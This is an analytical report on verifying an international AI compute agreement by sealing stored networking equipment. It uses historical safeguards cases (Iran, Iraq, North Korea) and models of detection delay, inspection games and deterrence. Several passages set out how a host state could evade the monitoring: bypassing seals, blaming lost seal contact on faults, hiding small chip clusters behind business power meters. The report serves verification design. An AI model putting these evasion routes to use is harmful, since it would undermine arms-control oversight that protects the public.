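A gap in monitoring a store would be easier to repair than the one at Karaj. If the inspectors had a complete list of tagged transceivers before the cameras went dark, they could return years later and check the contents against it. They would know what was missing, though not when it left or where it went. But if the agreement also limited the production of new switches, a gap in monitoring the factories would be as hard to repair as the one at Karaj.

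### After the attacks of 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but in November Iran declared the agreement terminated. Inspectors did return to some sites that had not been bombed, but stopped work again when the United States and Israel launched new attacks on 28 February 2026.

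The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the first attacks began. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. The agency cannot say how much of the stockpile still exists, in what form or where. It also "cannot provide any information" on how many centrifuges Iran has, because it has had no access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

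For the uranium, the agency at least has a good starting figure to compare with a new inventory. But even a careful inventory might not account for all of it, because bombing can destroy or bury material, and Iran could say that any missing uranium lay under the rubble. The host of a networking store could say the same about switches after an air strike or a fire. The parties could require the host to keep the debris for inspection, and could extend MIRI's rule for broken chips to anything the host reported as destroyed.

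The IAEA could see little from outside the country. Satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its more highly enriched uranium. The agency asked for access, and Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards impossible. Satellite pictures of a warehouse would have the same limits, because they would not show whether a truck was carrying transceivers.

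Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the IAEA has never inspected it. Inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency had never been able to record a first inventory there.

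Iran told the agency that month that it could not discuss inspections while under threat of attack, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports. Since the attacks of February 2026, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, and Iran had not let them back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Inspectors therefore had not begun the seal check that Grossi described in June 2026.

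The diplomatic response has been slow. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Fifteen months later, four Western governments proposed a resolution to complete the procedural step that the agency's statute requires after such a finding, and said the board had waited to give Iran more chances to comply (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). In November they were still pressing Iran to let inspectors return and accusing it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

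### Tagged equipment in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors monitored Iraqi factories whose equipment had both civilian and military uses. They put cameras in some factories and tagged thousands of items, including fermenters that could produce anthrax and vessels suitable for making chemical weapons, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. In November 1997, during a dispute over access, the chief inspector, Richard Butler, complained to the Security Council that Iraq had moved some equipment out of the cameras' view.

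The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. When they returned almost four years later, they had to find the tagged equipment again. UNMOVIC (2003), the UN commission then in charge of inspections, reported that its teams were verifying old tags, attaching new ones and choosing places for future cameras.

During the gap, Iraq put some equipment back into use. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* lists eight pieces of prohibited chemical equipment that Iraq declared it had reinstalled. UNMOVIC verified the declaration and decided that Iraq should destroy the equipment, but the inspectors left the country again in March 2003, before that happened.

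After the invasion, looters and scrap dealers emptied many of the monitored sites. UNMOVIC could watch them only by satellite. By March 2005 it had concluded that about 90 of the 353 sites with dual-use equipment had been looted or razed, according to UN News' *90 Iraqi dual-use sites looted or razed* (2005). An earlier UNMOVIC report (2004) described the status of the equipment as unknown, except for items that had turned up in foreign scrapyards.

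The first of those discoveries was partly luck. In January 2004 the IAEA visited a Rotterdam scrapyard to investigate a small amount of uranium ore in a shipment of scrap metal, the Arms Control Association reported. UNMOVIC staff noticed missile engines in the investigation's photographs, and in April they went to the yard and examined one. They established from its serial number that UN inspectors had tagged it and that Iraq had not declared it as fired, according to Fox News' *U.N.: Iraq sites with material to produce banned weapons cleaned out, destroyed*.

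Workers at the yard had seen up to a dozen similar engines that year, and others could have passed through unnoticed, according to Scoop's *Iraqi Missile Parts Discovered In Dutch Scrapyard*. The inspectors then found 20 more engines in Jordan, along with other equipment that still had its UN tags, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. Team Finds Parts of Banned Iraqi Missiles* (2004). The acting chief inspector, Demetrius Perricos, told the Security Council that nobody knew how much monitored material had left Iraq, according to Gulf News' *Missile engines found in scrapyard*.

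Long after the monitoring had collapsed, inspectors could still use the serial number and tags to show where an item came from, but only once someone had found it. A missile engine is easy to spot in a pile of scrap, whereas a stolen transceiver would look like millions of legal ones. A shared database of serial numbers for the stored equipment would help only if dealers and data centres checked it, and only against thieves who had not rewritten the transceiver's memory.

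### The sealed bunkers at Al Qaqaa

The best-known case of material missing from behind IAEA seals is from Al Qaqaa, a large military site south of Baghdad. In January 2003, nine bunkers there held 194.7 tonnes of HMX, a powerful explosive that can help set off a nuclear weapon. The agency had sealed the bunker doors.

Albright and Hinderstein (2004) report in *Fate of High Explosives at Al Qaqaa Still Unknown* that Iraq removed 32 tonnes of previously sealed HMX, about a seventh of the total, while the inspectors were away between 1998 and 2002. Iraq said it had used the explosive in industry because bombing had left it unable to make more, and the IAEA found this credible. Another tonne had been moved to a nearby site, and Iraq returned it on the agency's instructions.

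In mid-January 2003 inspectors took an inventory and put on fresh seals. According to HeraldNet's *Explosives feared in insurgent hands*, they visited again in March but did not look at the explosives because the seals were unbroken. An account on DVIDS, a US military news service, says the inspectors confirmed in March that the tagged items were still there, but if HeraldNet is right, they confirmed only that the seals were intact.

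This difference matters because the bunkers had another way in. ABC News' *Discrepancy Found in Explosives Amounts* reports that the inspectors' own documents noted that someone could remove the ventilation slats in the sides and empty a bunker without breaking its seal. The IAEA did not deny this. The Southeast Missourian's *UN says it warned US about explosives stockpile* reports that its spokeswoman, Melissa Fleming, said the inspectors had also checked the slats for tampering and had judged the confinement sufficient as long as they visited regularly. They could no longer visit after they pulled out on 16 March.

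The reports of a way around the seals were correct, but there is no evidence that anyone used it. Press accounts of the March visit mention the seals but not the slats. If the inspectors did not check the slats, the last firm evidence that the HMX was inside dates from January.

Nobody has established when the explosives disappeared. US troops reached the site around 10 April 2003, searched 32 bunkers and 87 other buildings, and found no sign of the explosives. Yet a television crew from Minneapolis filmed an intact seal on one bunker door, and Albright and Hinderstein used an IAEA list of seal numbers to match the seal to that bunker. Satellite pictures from November 2003 show at least four of the nine sealed bunkers still standing. Looters may have emptied the bunkers, or US troops may have destroyed the contents.

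The Iraqi government reported the loss in a letter dated 10 October 2004. Until then the IAEA had only satellite pictures, which Fleming said were of little use because the explosives were inside bunkers, according to the newspaper Dawn.

### North Korea removes the seals

North Korea stopped operating its nuclear plants at Yongbyon under a 1994 agreement with the United States, and the IAEA kept seals and cameras there to verify the freeze. In December 2002 a North Korean official, Ri Je Son, asked the agency to remove them from all the country's nuclear facilities. Ri wrote that North Korea would take "necessary measures unilaterally" if the agency did not act quickly. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, replied on 12 December, urging North Korea to leave the equipment alone and proposing an urgent meeting of technical experts, according to the IAEA (2002).

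North Korea went ahead nine days later, on 21 December, cutting most of the seals at the reactor and interfering with the cameras (IAEA, 2002). It then removed the seals at the pond that held about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium (IAEA, 2002). On 23 and 24 December it cut most of the seals at the plant that made fuel and at the plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel (IAEA, 2002).

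Yousry Abushady, who was responsible for the IAEA's work in North Korea, recalled in an agency account that the North Koreans covered the cameras and turned them to the wall while inspectors were present. Before leaving, the inspectors recovered the tapes and memory cards from all 15 cameras, so the agency kept its recordings from before the seals were removed.

According to the IAEA, ElBaradei argued that inspectors had to stay, even though the freeze was over, to install new seals and cameras and watch the reactor being loaded. North Korea expelled them at the end of the month. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

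The seals and cameras had worked as intended, and the outside world knew within a day or so that the freeze was over, but this did not stop North Korea from using the plutonium. The inspectors had also been watching only part of the programme. In January 2003, ElBaradei told the agency's board that North Korea had not clarified reports of a separate enrichment programme (USINFO, 2003).

### How far the comparison goes

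The time it took inspectors to learn of each removal depended mainly on whether they were still in the country and whether the government chose to tell them:

| Removal | When inspectors knew |
|---|---|
| Seals in North Korea, December 2002 | At least 9 days before |
| Seals in Iran, summer 2004 | About 6 days before |
| Seals in Iran, January 2006 | 3 days before |
| Cameras in Iran, June 2022 | 1 day before |
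| Sealed explosives in Iraq, 1998–2002 | Up to 4 years after |
| Missile engines in Iraq, after March 2003 | Up to about a year after |
| Sealed explosives in Iraq, after March 2003 | Up to 19 months after |

No inspector in these cases uncovered a secret theft by finding a damaged seal on a routine visit, so the cases are poor evidence of how well seals reveal theft. The lack of known thefts from behind IAEA seals could mean that the seals deter cheating. It could also mean that some state opened and reclosed a seal without being caught, since a successful secret diversion would not appear in the agency's reports. The attack tests described earlier are better evidence, despite their age.

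The three countries are also unusual. Most of the seals that the IAEA checks each year never appear in a special report to its board. The cases of Iran, Iraq and North Korea became famous because each country was already in a serious dispute over its weapons or nuclear programme. A networking agreement between rival powers might face similar disputes, but the record is not a reliable basis for estimating how often those disputes would lead someone to cut the seals.

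Iran and North Korea benefited from removing seals openly in ways that a host of networking equipment might not. Both could argue that they were ending a voluntary measure or responding to a broken promise, and both could use each step as pressure in negotiations. Iran described its suspension as voluntary and not legally binding. A treaty could make storage of the networking equipment compulsory, so that removing a seal would be a clear violation. This might make open removal rarer but secret removal more tempting. Legal obligations don't always prevent interference, however. ElBaradei warned North Korea that interfering with the seals would breach its safeguards agreement, and North Korea interfered with them anyway.

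Centrifuges are harder to replace than switches, which affects how a host would cheat. Export controls make centrifuges hard to buy, and Iran spent years obtaining parts and designs through smugglers before it could make its own. Sealing its parts and machine tools therefore put real limits on its programme. Companies sell switches and transceivers openly and in huge numbers, so a host might find it easier to buy new ones through a front company than to take them from a store with cameras in it. The store would therefore be of little use without controls on new sales.

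Centrifuges also take a long time to put to use, because a plant needs thousands of them, linked by pipes and supplied with uranium gas that the IAEA tracks separately. After the seals were broken, Iran took a month to get a single centrifuge working. Switches need only racks, power and cables, so a host that removed its seals openly might leave other countries much less time to react.

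## Would an alarm come before the equipment was back in use?

A state that diverts plutonium still has to turn it into parts for a weapon. The IAEA calls the time this takes the conversion time and uses it to decide how often inspectors should check each kind of material:

| Diverted material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
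| Pure compounds of these metals, and unused fuel that contains them | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA bases its estimates of conversion times on a worst case, in which the state has already built the factories it needs, practised with dummy parts and finished the rest of the weapon. The estimates leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The goals in the last column come from an older edition of the agency's glossary, which allowed longer periods in states where the IAEA had concluded that there was no undeclared material. An advisory group proposed such goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

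Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council argues in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the goals allow too much time. Cochran considers the conversion time for metal realistic, and a month is at least three times as long. In July 1945, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even detection within ten days would be too late for diplomacy, in Cochran's view, because the IAEA's staff could not finish a report to its board in that time, let alone bring the case to the UN Security Council. Cochran concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold a bomb's worth of such material.

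The IAEA appears not to have published a rebuttal, but its glossary suggests one. The agency aims to deter diversion through "the risk of early detection", and a state that expects to be exposed within weeks may decide not to start. The IAEA admits that this effect is essentially impossible to quantify. The effect also depends on the state fearing what happens after exposure. If the state needs only a few weeks' head start, Cochran's objection still holds.

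### From the store to a training run

For networking equipment, the equivalent of conversion time is reinstallation time, which is how long it takes to return withdrawn equipment to a working training cluster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how long it takes to build an AI data centre among the questions that still need research. The durations below are all assumptions.

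Suppose the host secretly takes 410 crates of transceivers and 64 pallets of switches, enough to connect about 6,560 accelerators, and leaves substitutes in their place. The accelerators are already in racks with power and cooling, and technicians have laid the optical fibres.

| Step | Assumed work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Ten people work 12 hours a day and spend half an hour on each crate or pallet | 2 |
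| Transport | Trucks drive to the site and unload | 1 |
| Installation and cabling | Forty technicians work 10 hours a day and spend an hour on each switch and a minute on each transceiver | 3 |
| Testing | Engineers trace bad connections and do trial runs | 7 |
| Reinstallation time | | 13 |

If the technicians also had to lay the 19,680 fibre cables, at ten minutes each, they would need another eight days. The parties could therefore gain some time cheaply by removing the cables along with the equipment they connect.

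At the speeds assumed earlier, the cluster would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on day 17, after about four days of training. It would match the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B after another five and a half months, on about day 181. Developers save copies of the model during training, so a host that had to stop halfway would still have a useful, though weaker, model.

Building a new site might take the host another year. This would not necessarily give inspectors an extra year, because the host would build the site before taking the equipment from storage. Construction time helps inspectors only if someone notices the construction, or if the host takes the equipment before the site is ready.

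Somebody might well notice a site running 6,560 accelerators. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, including cooling. At that rate, the site would use 10.7 megawatts. Parshall notes that satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts. A host that stole a tenth as much equipment would need only about a megawatt, well below that level.

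The host may not need a new site, because it could put the network back into a declared data centre that it uses for inference. Inspectors could watch these data centres for signs of training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, found that the best attempt to disguise a training run escaped detection only about one time in seven after a day, and required 93 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model. Power meters at a declared data centre would therefore probably raise a second alarm on about day 14, shortly before the run passed the limit.

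### How long can a secret run last?

The host could also train more slowly with less equipment. Rahman uses a simple model to estimate how long a run can last before it stops being worthwhile. A developer that starts later has less time to train but can use better chips, better methods and a larger budget. Suppose these advantages together grow at a continuous rate g per year, and the developer has to finish by a fixed date. A run of T years then achieves an amount of training proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g.

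At today's rates, computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 each year, training efficiency by a factor of 3, and spending on the largest runs by a factor of 3.5. The rate g is the sum of the natural logarithms of these factors, about 2.67, so the longest worthwhile run lasts about 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that under a halt the three would grow by only 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year, respectively. Parshall calculates from these figures that a run could usefully last about 740 days.

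A halt would therefore make slow cheating more attractive, but a slow run also gives inspectors more time to find it. Even if the host stole only the 41 crates considered earlier, it could pass the draft treaty's limit in two years, though it could not match Llama 3.1-405B.

### How long would inspectors take to find out?

Suppose inspectors visit every T days and have the same chance p of discovering the theft at each visit. On average they need 1/p visits. If the host acts just after a visit, the average detection delay is therefore

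T/p

If the host acts at a random moment, the next visit comes after T/2 days on average. Inspectors then need another 1/p − 1 visits, so the average delay is

T/2 + T(1 − p)/p

| Days between visits | p = 95%, just after a visit | p = 95%, random moment | p = 50%, just after a visit | p = 50%, random moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.4 days | 3.9 days | 14 days | 10.5 days |
| 30 | 31.6 days | 16.6 days | 60 days | 45 days |
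| 90 | 94.7 days | 49.7 days | 180 days | 135 days |
| 365 | 384 days | 202 days | 730 days | 548 days |

Inspectors who visited monthly would usually discover the theft only after the equipment was running again. If the host acted just after a visit, the cluster would be ready on day 13, but the inspectors would not return until day 30. Even weekly visits would leave little time to respond.

A 95 per cent chance at every visit would also require inspectors to repeat the whole yearly sample of crates and pallets each time. Monthly visits would then take about 2,200 inspector-days a year instead of 183.

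A cheaper plan is to divide the yearly sample of 299 crates into 12 monthly samples of about 25. Each visit would have only a 22 per cent chance of exposing the theft of 410 crates, but the chance of discovery within a year would be about 95 per cent, the same as if inspectors checked all 299 crates in one yearly visit. If the host acted just after a visit, the average delay before discovery would be about 136 days with monthly visits and 384 days with yearly ones. Monthly visits would therefore expose the theft about eight months sooner on average, though they would require some extra travel.

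Inspectors can also visit at random times, once a month on average. Their chance of discovering the theft within t days is then 1 − e^(−pt/30). With p at 95 per cent, this is about 34 per cent by day 13, when the cluster is ready, 42 per cent by day 17, when it passes the treaty limit, and 85 per cent by day 60. The average delay is 31.6 days, the same as for a host that acts just after a regular monthly visit, but the host can no longer choose a time when it knows that nobody will come for a month.

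### Reading the seals from a distance

Electronic seals could shorten the delay much more, because inspectors could query all 960 container seals in the example store every day without travelling. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) reports that inspectors at German spent-fuel stores need about five minutes per seal. They may have only two or three hours of a one-day visit for this work, enough for 24 to 36 seals.

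If a remote seal detects an opening, the inspectors can know within a day. But if the host has found a way to defeat the seal, reading it more often doesn't help. Suppose inspectors combine random monthly visits with seals that have a 50 per cent chance of revealing the theft. The chance of an alarm by day 13 would then be 67 per cent, up from 34 per cent with the visits alone. The average delay would fall to about 16 days, but this average is misleading, because half of the thefts would cause an alarm at once and the rest would go unnoticed for a month on average.

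The host could also cut the connection and blame a technical fault, so the agreement should treat a loss of contact with a seal as an alarm. For instance, if a seal failed to report for a day, inspectors could have the right to visit it within the next two days. Without such a rule, the host could get the two weeks it needs by blaming a broken cable.

### Inspection games

A host that plans a theft will study the inspectors' habits, and the inspectors will try to anticipate its plan. Mathematicians model this contest as an inspection game. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines this as a model in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party keeps to agreed rules, when that party may have reasons to break them and will choose its violation strategically. In quality control, by contrast, faults occur by chance and do not adapt to the inspection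 schedule.

The 2010 study by the same two researchers applies the idea to sealed casks of spent fuel at Lingen in Germany. In its model, the operator tries to maximize the detection delay while the inspectors try to minimize it. A full inventory at the end of the year catches anything the visits missed. The table gives the average delay when both sides play as well as they can, unannounced visits can happen at any time, and inspectors never overlook a violation.

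| Unannounced visits in a year | Operator fixes its plan in advance | Operator can wait and see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 days | 183 days |
| 2 | 78 days | 122 days |

The delays in the last column are the same as for evenly spaced visits. An operator that can watch the inspectors leave will act afterwards, so surprise does not shorten the average delay. Surprise does help when the operator can't tell whether a check has taken place. A host always knows when inspectors enter the store, but it might not know when they read a seal remotely or which camera pictures they review. This is another advantage of remote monitoring, provided the monitoring equipment doesn't reveal when the inspectors use it.

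The study also found that one thorough visit can produce the same delay as two less reliable ones. A treaty that specified only the number of visits would therefore leave out their reliability, the other factor that determines the delay.

Other games treat time differently. *Imperfect inspection games over time* assumes that the inspector's loss grows steadily with each day that detection is delayed, and it allows for both missed violations and false alarms. *Timely inspection and deterrence* instead sets a critical time, after which detection no longer meets the agreement's objectives. *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities* (2001) applies such a deadline to facilities that store large numbers of identical items, as a transceiver store would.

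Day 13 is a deadline if the parties want to keep the cluster from starting. Once it has started, each further day gives the host a somewhat better model, so a late alarm still helps, though less than an early one.

Bernhard von Stengel's *Recursive inspection games* deals with repeated thefts. The inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and the other side can see when each inspection happens. The reward can vary from theft to theft, and may be greatest for completing a series that yields enough material for a bomb. A host that collected transceivers in small batches would be in a similar position, since a few crates are of little use until there are enough to connect a cluster.

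Under what von Stengel considers reasonable assumptions, the inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many thefts have already succeeded. The inspector can therefore follow it despite not knowing that number. However, the game understates the chance of detecting a swap, because its inspector can discover a theft only by inspecting in the period when it happens, whereas substitutes in a crate remain there for later inspectors to find.

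### From alarm to response

An alarm is only the start. Suppose the inspectors need five days to confirm it by the procedure outlined earlier, and governments then take 30 days to decide what to do and to make it effective. The response would come 35 days after the alarm, and the cluster would be training for much of that time:

| How inspectors discover the theft | Average day of the alarm | Day of the response | Training completed by then |
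|---|---|---|---|
| A remote seal reports the opening | 1 | 36 | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Monthly visits with p = 95% | 32 | 67 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Monthly visits with p = 22% | 136 | 171 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Yearly visits with p = 95% | 384 | 419 | More than 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last three rows assume that the host acts just after a visit. In every row, the run passes the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP before anyone stops it. But with remote seals or thorough monthly visits, the response would come well before the run matched Llama 3.1-405B's training compute.

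Once the seals report within a day, almost all the remaining delay is political. To stop the run before it passed the limit, the parties would have to confirm the alarm and respond within about 16 days. They could agree on the first steps in advance. For example, a confirmed swap could give inspectors access to every large group of accelerators within 24 hours and oblige the host to keep those accelerators switched off until the inspection was finished. This would work only at sites the inspectors knew about, and only if the host complied.

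Thirty days may also be optimistic. In the Iranian case, the IAEA's members were still pressing for renewed inspections well over a year after its board had found non-compliance. Avenhaus and Krieger preferred to minimise the delay rather than set a critical time, partly because the international reaction to violations is slow. A deadline of a few days is hard to justify if governments will take months to respond.

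Governments might respond to a theft by resuming AI development themselves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. The time available to respond is those 12 months minus the time the leader needs to restart. Compared with a year, the 67 days for monthly visits would still be useful.

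However, the window shrinks as the pause continues, because Gan assumes both countries keep adding computing power. After 24 months, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. A shorter window requires more monitoring, and in Gan's example, after 18.9 months the monitoring becomes too expensive for the two countries to accept. This happens after 14.8 months if the leader needs one month to restart, and after 10.9 months if it needs two.

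Storing networking equipment would delay both the cheat and the country that wanted to respond, because both would need time to reinstall switches that had been under seal. An agreement that also stopped the growth in computing power would slow Gan's clock. Without such a limit, the host's accelerators might become so numerous or so fast that a small stolen network would be enough.

### How likely must detection be?

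Monitoring may deter a host even if the inspectors would probably miss the theft. Under a rule that Parshall takes from Avenhaus and Morton Canty, cheating is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is less than gain/(gain + penalty). The gain is what the host would win by cheating successfully, and the penalty is what it would lose if caught, both compared with keeping to the agreement.

In Gan's example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A country that cheats could gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, so a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent, is enough to deter it. This supports the IAEA's emphasis on deterrence over certain detection. But Gan chose these values for illustration and had no evidence to guide some of the most important ones. Deterring a host that expected to gain nine times as much as it could lose would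 require a 90 per cent chance of detection.

Relying on a 32 per cent chance of an alarm to deter cheating also leaves the other country badly exposed, because a host that misjudges the risk or cheats anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Only alarms that come early enough for a response count towards the 32 per cent. Discovery after the AI model is finished may embarrass the host, but in Gan's model it doesn't restore the balance.

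### Ways around the store

If the host leaves the agreement openly, it needs no substitutes or secrecy and can take much more equipment. Suppose it removes the network of a complete cluster with 65,536 accelerators and uses 400 technicians to install it at a prepared site. With the same working speeds, a day for transport and a week for testing, the cluster would be ready after 11 days. It would pass the draft treaty's limit within another 11 hours and match Llama 3.1-405B after about four weeks in all, compared with six months for the secret theft.

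The seals and cameras would reveal an open exit at once, so other governments would have those four weeks to react. Better seals could not give them more time. The parties could lengthen the period by also removing fibres and racks, taking out part of the power supply, or keeping some of the equipment in another country.

A host could also leave the stored equipment untouched and buy a second network. At the prices assumed earlier, the switches and transceivers for 6,560 accelerators would cost about $68 million. This is a small sum for a state, and delivery might be the only delay. Any warning would have to come from manufacturers, customs officers or intelligence agencies, or from monitoring of the accelerators.

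Equipment that never entered the store is even harder to find, especially if the host spreads it over sites of up to 16 H100s, which the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. Scher and colleagues propose searching for hidden chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

Parshall estimates how many random inspections a year in the United States would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one island within two years. An island of 16 H100s uses about as much electricity as 20 households, so it would stand out on an ordinary meter. A careful evader would therefore hide it behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much. About 235,000 sites are large enough. The table shows the estimates. The last column assumes that the evader may also use somewhat larger islands, also hidden in much larger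 businesses.

| Secret training run | Islands of 16 H100s | Inspections a year | Inspections a year in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

A large run is easier to find because it needs more islands. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The estimate assumes that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips. It also assumes that nobody has falsified the electricity data, which is reasonable when a government is searching for private cheats. But if the host itself is cheating, it may control the power company and could falsify the readings.

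Two years is also a long detection delay. It was chosen because a secret run under a halt could usefully last about that long, so inspectors might find the first island only when the model was nearly finished. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), finding hidden computing capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as the limit on permitted computing falls. Better algorithms would force the parties to lower that limit over time, and better chips would let the same computing power fit into smaller buildings.
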